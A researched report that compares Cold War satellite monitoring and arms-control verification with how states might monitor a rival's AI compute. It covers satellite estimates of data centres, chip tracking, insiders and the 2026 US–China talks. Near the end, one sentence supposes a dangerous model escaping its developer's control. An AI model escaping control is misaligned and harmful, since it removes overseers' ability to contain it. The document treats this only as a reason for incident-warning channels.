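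The satellites helped in at least one crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to Muszyński-Sulima, CORONA photographs of Eastern Europe showed that Soviet allies were raising the readiness of their forces only slightly, so Kennedy could judge that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. The satellites did not help over Cuba itself, where cloud spoiled a mission launched in late September.

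However, the long peace began fifteen years before the first spy satellites. The superpowers got through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War without them, so they did not need satellites to avoid war with each other, at least in those years. Gaddis's critics also point to causes that were present throughout. The two countries had no border dispute with each other, and E-International Relations cites a study of disputes between 1816 and 1980 in which a quarter of those between neighbours led to war, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Other scholars found that periods of peace between major powers had often lasted as long as 42 years.

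The satellites may still have offset a growing danger. After about 1960 both countries had many more weapons that could reach the other within half an hour, so a mistake would have been far more destructive than in 1948. But Gaddis's argument rests on a single pair of rivals, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without satellites to test it.

### Early and Gartzke's statistics

The political scientists Early and Gartzke (2021) tried to get around this problem in *Spying from Space* by studying many pairs of states between 1950 and 2010. They compared which states had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They counted only disputes that killed large numbers of people.

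Pairs of countries were less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, a pattern that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The effect was especially strong when both had them. The result held after accounting for alliances, power and distance, according to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science website.

Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. Most intelligence loses its value once the target knows about it, because the target can change its plans or silence the source. A satellite remains useful even when everyone knows it is there, since an army can't easily hide the tanks and supplies it needs for an invasion. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they argued that this makes successful invasions harder for most countries.

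The finding counts against the pessimistic view that satellites mainly helped attackers choose targets. If that were true, states with satellites should have fought more serious conflicts, not fewer.

But very few states had reconnaissance satellites for most of this period. During the Cold War, only the United States, the Soviet Union and, from the 1970s, China had their own. All three also had nuclear weapons, which are another reason not to attack a country. Statistical controls can separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons only if enough states had one without the other. The superpowers provide especially little evidence, because they had also avoided open war with each other before 1960.

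The explanation has limits, because a government may attack even when it knows its rival is watching. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States had watched Russian forces gather by satellite for months and had publicly warned of an attack. Russia lost the advantage of surprise and invaded anyway. This is only one war, so it cannot refute a tendency measured over sixty years.

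### The same photographs as a target list

The September 1961 estimate that ended fears of a missile gap also identified Soviet missile complexes by name and noted that they were "soft", meaning that nothing protected them from a nearby nuclear explosion. The surrounding woods hid them from people on the ground but not from a satellite. The United States had 63 intercontinental missiles and a large bomber force, and knowing where the Soviet missiles were gave it a much better chance of destroying them in a first strike.

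Khrushchev had complained about this. American photographs could make Washington less afraid while giving Moscow good reason to be more afraid. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has an incentive to fire them early.

Silos later reduced the danger. From early 1964 CORONA photographed new Soviet launchers in single, widely separated silos. By late 1968, according to David's figures, 754 of the 896 Soviet intercontinental missiles were in silos. An attacker who knew where a silo was still had to land a warhead very close to it, and one warhead could no longer destroy several missiles. Satellites could still count the launchers as easily as before. The Soviet Union may have built the silos partly because of the satellites, but the United States was putting its missiles in silos too.

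The protection weakened as missiles became more accurate, and satellites also helped improve that accuracy. The Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) describes research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who used newly declassified documents to challenge the view that reconnaissance satellites were mainly stabilising. He treats them as part of an American effort in the late Cold War to gain a military advantage through technology.

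The exposure of Soviet weakness may also have contributed to the Cuban crisis. In October 1961, a month after the new estimate, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made the American advantage public, saying that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as it had been hit. Wettig links the end of Khrushchev's missile bluff to his decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

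If Wettig is right, better American information helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. But the photographs revealed a weakness that already existed, and Khrushchev could have waited for his new missiles instead of sending missiles to Cuba. He may also have wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. Without the main Soviet documents, historians cannot say how much the loss of his bluff influenced his decision.

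### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

Monitoring helps rivals agree on arms limits, but it can also make an agreement too dangerous to accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this problem to explain why states seldom limit their weapons even though doing so would save both sides money. In its model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches it.

The state that might cheat compares what it could gain with what it could lose. Let *S* be the most that keeping the agreement could be worth to it, and *G* the gain from successfully acquiring the forbidden weapons, both measured against what it would get if the agreement collapsed. Cheating costs *k* and has a chance *λ* (lambda) of succeeding in each period. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the rival detects the attempt with probability *τ* (tau). As in the earlier calculation about tolerating satellites,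 *δ* is the weight that the state gives the next period. The state will keep the agreement if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The agreement ends if the rival catches the attempt before it succeeds. It also ends if the cheating succeeds, because the rival can then see the new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost.

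Suppose that *S* is 2, *G* is 5, *k* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9. If cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the rival needs a 91 per cent chance of detection. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much better monitoring.

Better monitoring usually reveals more than whether a state is keeping an agreement. An inspector looking for banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base or discover that the troops are badly equipped. If the rival learns enough, it may do better by attacking or starting an arms race than by keeping the agreement. The watched state can foresee this, so it will refuse monitoring beyond a certain point.

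An agreement is possible only if the monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but not so revealing that it invites an attack. If the watched state in the example can safely allow up to a 60 per cent chance of detection, the two sides can agree when 31 per cent is enough to deter cheating, but not when 91 per cent is needed. In the second case, both would still prefer to avoid the cost of arming.

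Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown, so a thorough search would also have shown his enemies how he was protected. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

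States can avoid the problem if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

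### Where the satellites fell

Coe and Vaynman put SALT I in the same category as the battleship treaties, because each side could check it without inspectors. In an online appendix, they compare it with an American proposal of 1964 to freeze the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences. That proposal required extensive inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and a senior American official later said the idea was no more acceptable to the Americans. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had since made inspectors unnecessary.

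That is only part of the explanation. CORONA had been flying for more than three years when the United States proposed the freeze, and later in 1964 the CIA was using its photographs to count Soviet missiles. By 1972, negotiators had also decided to limit launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves, and the Soviet Union had caught up. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, whereas the Interim Agreement left it with more land-based launchers than the United States.

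Unilateral monitoring didn't remove the trade-off either. According to a 1963 paper that Coe and Vaynman quote, American officials thought the Soviet Union feared inspectors mainly because access to its territory "might yield additional target information". Satellites were already collecting such information. Moscow could keep inspectors out by refusing an agreement, but it couldn't stop the satellites that way. By 1972 the Soviet Union had already suffered most of the harm that satellite monitoring could do to its security, so accepting that monitoring in a treaty did little further harm.

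Both sides did make a concession in 1972, when they promised not to hide what the agreements limited. Coe and Vaynman count leaving activities unconcealed as a form of cooperation, so SALT I was slightly more open than their comparison with the battleship treaties suggests. The Soviet Union could accept this for missile silos because they were hard to hide anyway and could survive all but a very accurate attack. Its unprotected missiles of 1961 had been just as easy to count but much easier to destroy. If Soviet leaders had been able to choose then, they would probably have refused to let the United States see those missiles, as they had refused Open Skies in 1955.

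Satellites could not monitor mobile missiles well enough, so the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the mobile SS-20, needed inspectors. The United States at first demanded access to any suspect site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because even the factory that made the breakfast cereal could have been open to inspection. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

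The negotiators settled for more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory that had made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, American inspectors used a radiation sensor at the gate to measure part of each missile through its container. They could tell which type it was without seeing how it was built. Satellite photographs could not be limited in this way, because a picture clear enough to count a country's silos also showed where they were.

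## What can a state see of a rival's AI development without its consent?

A state can photograph a rival's large AI data centres from orbit and estimate roughly how much compute they hold. It can learn far less about what the chips are doing, and photographs don't show how good the resulting models are. American analysts had a similar problem in the Cold War, when their satellites could count Soviet missiles but not the warheads on them. But they at least knew what a missile was for. A data centre can be used to train a new AI model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and it may look the same from above both times.

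*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, lists five ways a state could watch a rival without its permission: using satellites and other sensors, monitoring electricity, studying customs records, following large payments and encouraging insiders to talk. The paper calls all five "national technical means", extending a Cold War term for monitoring equipment to cover informers.

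Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treated satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods, most of which need the watched state's cooperation. They thought only ordinary national intelligence (human sources, intercepted signals and computer intrusion) might work without that cooperation, and they considered its effectiveness unclear. Their task was harder than finding buildings, because they wanted to check compliance with rules about models, data and code.

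Most proposals focus on compute because it is the most visible ingredient of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that data and algorithms are easy to copy and move, whereas large-scale computing needs a lot of equipment at one or more physical sites. Outsiders can also count chips and measure their speed.

### Recognising a data centre from above

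AI chips produce so much heat that a data centre's cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, on the roof or the ground beside it. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, it tells them apart from warehouses and factories by looking for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. To count the fans, it needs pictures in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres or less, which companies now sell. American spy satellites could already show objects half that size in the 1970s, so governments can presumably see more detail than Epoch AI.

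Finding the sites is harder than measuring them. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, a permit or a company announcement, and then looks for it. When it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish a lot. A government has better cameras, but a secretive rival would give it fewer clues about where to look.

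A rival could also build underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump the heat into a large body of water. Some ordinary buildings are already hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment gets hotter. Epoch has also made mistakes with visible equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

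### Two sites, in the Emirates and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), tested what commercial and free satellite pictures can show. An FAS analyst followed the construction of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and identified the equipment at a working one, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

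In October 2024 the company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site at Ajman. A free European satellite picture from the day before confirmed this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but said in April that the first phase would finish in December 2026, which fits the pictures much better.

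In Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. The FAS analyst saw a third, about as big as the 150-megawatt one, and inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimate for the site, based on the cooling equipment, was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300.

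Aerial photographs also revealed that xAI was running more gas turbines than it should have. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in April 2025. After local complaints it began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture in October showed 12. FAS notes that the turbines could have been counted by satellite in April as well. A state watching a rival would have to use a satellite, because flying a plane over the rival's territory would violate its airspace, as the U-2 flights did.

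These are useful corrections to company publicity, but both locations were already public, and neither company was trying to hide a data centre from a hostile government. FAS doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from scratch, and it thinks the pictures are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may even show where the rows of computers will stand, but afterwards little changes on the outside except the cars.

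Infrared cameras detect heat, so they might show whether a finished site is running, but they would not show what its computers were working on. HotSat-2, a commercial infrared satellite that the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. FAS expects this to be enough to pick out warm buildings and other equipment, but it has not tested the idea.

### Electricity, shipments and money

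A data centre's electricity supply limits how much computing it can do. Wasil and colleagues argue that a state able to measure the power reaching a site could estimate the site's computation and perhaps notice an unauthorised training run. They expected such estimates to be coarse and useful only for detecting large violations. A data centre typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so an analyst has to allow for cooling and other uses. A rival is unlikely to publish its data centres' power use, and a foreign government might need to steal the figures from the grid operator. The rival could also put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be harder to measure separately.

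Customs records can show a sudden rise in imports of AI chips, or of the machines and materials for making them. This method is attractive because the supply chain is narrow. The UN board says one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres. But the reliable versions of their plan need inspectors or tracking devices, which require the rival's consent. Without them, a state can lose track of smuggled chips.

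Customs records are also of little use when a country makes its own chips, as China does, so analysts have to estimate production from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026.

Governments can also look for AI development in payments, by asking banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware and comparing the reports with customs data, though a buyer can hide behind shell companies. Wasil and colleagues cite as precedents American programmes to catch money launderers and to check what foreign buyers do with American weapons. Neither closely matches the case of a rival state whose banks and customs service help hide the purchases.

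### Public records, insiders and network intelligence

Public documents often contain more information than satellite images. In the United States, applications for air-quality permits list generators and sometimes include blueprints. China publishes less, but a local government announcement helped Epoch AI work out when one Huawei building was complete.

China's total data centre capacity is still very uncertain. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such data. They count more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity in total, including sites that do no AI work. They attribute the disagreement partly to the biggest tenant, which files no annual report with American regulators, and to landlords that have never listed on a stock exchange.

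Insiders can reveal details of a rival's AI development that can't be photographed. In 2026 a leaked transcript from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, covered the company's computing equipment, how it trained its models and how well Huawei's systems worked. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes the transcript as valuable because it is so specific, and compares its claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. Leaks need such checking because the speaker may be wrong or trying to impress someone.

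Wasil and colleagues propose encouraging informers with money, legal protection and secure ways to make contact. They cite the American financial regulator, which awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. But those informers were reporting to their own government, and someone who passes AI secrets to a foreign government may go to prison for espionage. Baker and colleagues think the value of insiders depends on how many people a project needs and how loyal they are, so a state could protect a secret by keeping the team small.

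Network intelligence means intercepting a rival's communications or getting into its computers. It might reach training records, code and test results, which no satellite can. Baker and colleagues warn that it is more adversarial than other methods and that third parties would find the results harder to check. It also resembles theft, because a state that broke into a developer's network to learn about a model might also be able to copy the weights, and the developer could not easily tell which the intruder had intended.

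### From cooling towers to 90 days of computation

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's estimates for it show how much an outsider can work out about a site in a rival country, and how the uncertainty grows with each further inference.

Epoch AI calculates the power available for computing from a site's cooling equipment. It estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then multiplies by the number of units and allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied.

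Going by the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half of it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This is weaker evidence of accuracy because the researchers had used the same figures to help adjust the model. They expect 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

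*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. It excludes a group of nearly identical buildings to the north, which have far fewer cooling towers and probably could not support powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding area, which lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts.

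By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images around them, a sign that they were turning. The three buildings account for 170 megawatts.

Because no picture showed the chips, Epoch AI inferred their type from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. It estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network.

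Analysts compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The Horinger chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Each H100 can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. Multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by this speed and by the 7.776 million seconds in ninety days gives the most that the site could compute in that time.

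| Horinger, three buildings | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing (megawatts) | 121 | 170 | 238 |
| Ascend chips | 81,000 | 113,000 | 158,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 36,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Operations per second | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations in 90 days at full speed | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations in 90 days at 30, 40 and 50 per cent of full speed | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

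The ranges for power and chips apply Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The next three rows use Epoch's wider interval for H100-equivalents. The last row allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other, and its percentages are illustrative assumptions. In that row, the high figure is more than six times the low one. A developer that trained with 16-bit numbers would get roughly half as many operations.

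Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. In 90 days, Horinger could do roughly 17 times as much on the low estimate and 110 times as much on the high one. The gap would be smaller today, because the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to the UN board.

The estimate is good enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, and even if Horinger were at the top of its range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large. The estimate would be much less useful for checking a treaty limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, which falls well inside the range. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months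 since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

A developer could avoid building one conspicuous site by spreading a training run across several. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging the adjustments they make to its weights, which is easiest over the fast connections inside a single data centre. If each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results less often, slower long-distance links can be enough. Scher and Thiergart expect progress in such methods to let many data centres effectively act as one. They think a large run could use groups of as few as 5,000 chips.

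At the power use per chip estimated for Horinger, 5,000 chips would need about 7.5 megawatts. It would take 23 such sites to match Horinger's number of chips, and each would use far less than the 50 to 100 megawatts at which FAS starts to call a data centre "hyperscale". They could be inside existing offices or industrial buildings. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute that it misses.

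How well this works at the largest scale is less certain. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that links computing centres in 40 cities, and its operators claim 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the figure, but their claim is weak evidence that anyone can train a leading model this way. Developers with nothing to hide will probably still prefer large sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that an agreement against large training runs would give a cheat a reason to put up with the inconvenience of spreading training across sites.

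A developer can also rent compute abroad, where satellites watching its home country will miss it. Chinese users will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report citing the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. American satellites could photograph the foreign buildings, but the photographs would not show who the customers were.

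### What the chips are doing

The dense cooling at Horinger suggests that it houses AI chips, and Huawei's documents describe servers there that the company designed mainly for large AI models. Cottier and Bye still think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often cannot tell which companies use a data centre or how much of it they use, because many rental agreements are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

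An observer would also find it difficult to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an observer could reliably tell the two apart by power consumption if the rival was trying to deceive it. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, but the rival would have to grant it. The distinction matters because a busy data centre may be running a popular chatbot or training a new model that will put the rival ahead.

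### Progress without new buildings

Better algorithms and better data let a developer train a stronger model on the same chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this by combining published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that improvements in data had made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over the period. The experiments were tiny, at no more than 10¹⁹ operations each, and leading companies have methods and data that they do not publish, so their gains may be quite different.

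In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at its progress by publishing the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

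This may have a more ordinary explanation than OpenAI's algorithms suddenly improving seven times as fast. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. If that is right, a satellite could have photographed much of the hardware and measured OpenAI's potential before the models improved, but it could not have shown when the company learned to use that potential.

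For about nine months, outsiders did not have the figures that revealed the change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the equivalent data for Anthropic, a rival developer, and noted that companies rarely share such data.

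Kaplan also pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A state that obtained a rival's loss figures would therefore not know what the finished model could do. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it. Before that, an outsider depends on leaks, intrusion or the company's word, and the UN board warns that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify. A foreign intelligence service could answer more of these questions by stealing the weights and testing the model, but it would then also be able to use the model.

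## Do governments tolerate this kind of monitoring now?

The United States and China seem to tolerate being watched from a distance. Neither appears to have protested publicly about satellite pictures of its data centres. But China has objected to American plans for chips that report their own location, and both governments try to stop insiders from passing on AI secrets. Their talks in 2026 produced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but no announced agreement on how either could check what the other was doing.

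### Left alone: pictures of data centres

Epoch AI has published detailed estimates of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, based partly on satellite pictures. FAS has published a picture of an Alibaba data centre at Zhangbei, in northern China, with its exact coordinates. Anyone can buy such pictures for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Neither government is known to have tried to stop companies from selling them, or to have camouflaged an AI data centre, although good camouflage would be hard to discover.

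This silence may only mean indifference. The pictures show roughly how much compute a site could hold, which its owner may be happy to advertise. They come mostly from companies and research groups, and a government might react differently if a rival's intelligence service announced that it was doing the same. There was stronger evidence that the Soviet Union had come to accept American satellites, because it first objected to them and then stopped. Nobody has recorded a similar change over pictures of data centres.

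Governments do object when satellite pictures help an enemy in a war. The State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing images that helped Iran strike American forces in the Middle East, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The case did not involve AI development, but a government might object as strongly to pictures of its data centres if it thought someone was using the pictures to plan an attack.

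### Protested: chips that report their location

American export rules restrict which AI chips China can buy, and smugglers try to get around them. Checking where chips are has become a leading proposal for enforcing the rules, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

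In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed computer chips, was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced that May, concentrated on location. It would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

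On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip it sold in China. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors (Fortune, 2025). *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, presented the summons as a way to protect Chinese users' data and networks.

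The regulator published no proof that the H20 could be tracked or shut down, but its worry that tracking might lead to remote control was reasonable, since Foster's original plan had combined the two. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act avoided mandatory "kill switches" and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. It left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for a later study. Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

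China may also have had commercial reasons to cast doubt on American chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American policy, and the low number of orders doesn't prove that buyers feared being tracked. China can avoid this kind of monitoring by using Chinese chips, but it can't choose which satellites pass overhead.

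The American chip industry has resisted tracking too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment on his account. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company had already developed optional software that could use signal delays to show which country a chip was in. Opponents also argue that tracking features may lead foreign governments to distrust American chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

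A House committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, and by November Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the Commerce Department could choose methods other than signals from the chip, such as "periodic" inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman reasonably objects that a smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips out, or back in, before the inspection.

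Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials, without waiting for the law, had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips and servers that they thought might be diverted to China. It also reported that some resellers had found and removed the trackers. Those resellers wanted to evade American export rules, so their resistance does not show what the Chinese government thought of the practice.

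### Actively resisted: copied models and human spies

American companies and officials have objected much more strongly to Chinese developers copying their models. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it can copy the model without stealing the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a later memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios.

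Distillation and weight theft go beyond monitoring because they give the rival some or all of the model's abilities. But a developer cannot always tell distillation from testing, since both involve asking the model questions. A company that blocks suspicious accounts to prevent distillation may also stop a foreign government from finding out what the model can do.

Governments also try to control people who know AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. Prosecutors treated this as theft for commercial gain and to benefit the Chinese state. An employee who leaked the same files to help China check an AI agreement would probably have faced charges too.

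China has tried to keep its AI specialists from travelling. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China could also have wanted to keep its specialists from taking jobs abroad.

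In November 2026, after allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent compute. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the scandal. Yet Bessent said that the allegations did not come up when Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, three days later. Governments usually expect rivals to spy on them, and they can tolerate this to the extent of not letting each case disrupt diplomacy, while still trying to catch the spies.

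### What the 2026 talks agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists who reviewed the first meeting, held in Beijing in May, saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels for talks. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

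It was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wu (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* while officials were still negotiating, and noted that the idea had survived considerable mistrust, including the accusations of AI theft.

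A warning channel is much easier to accept than monitoring because each government decides what to report. It could help if a dangerous model escaped its developer's control and both governments wanted to contain it, but it would be little use for discovering a project that one of them wanted to hide.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government could share its methods without letting the other test its models or see the results.

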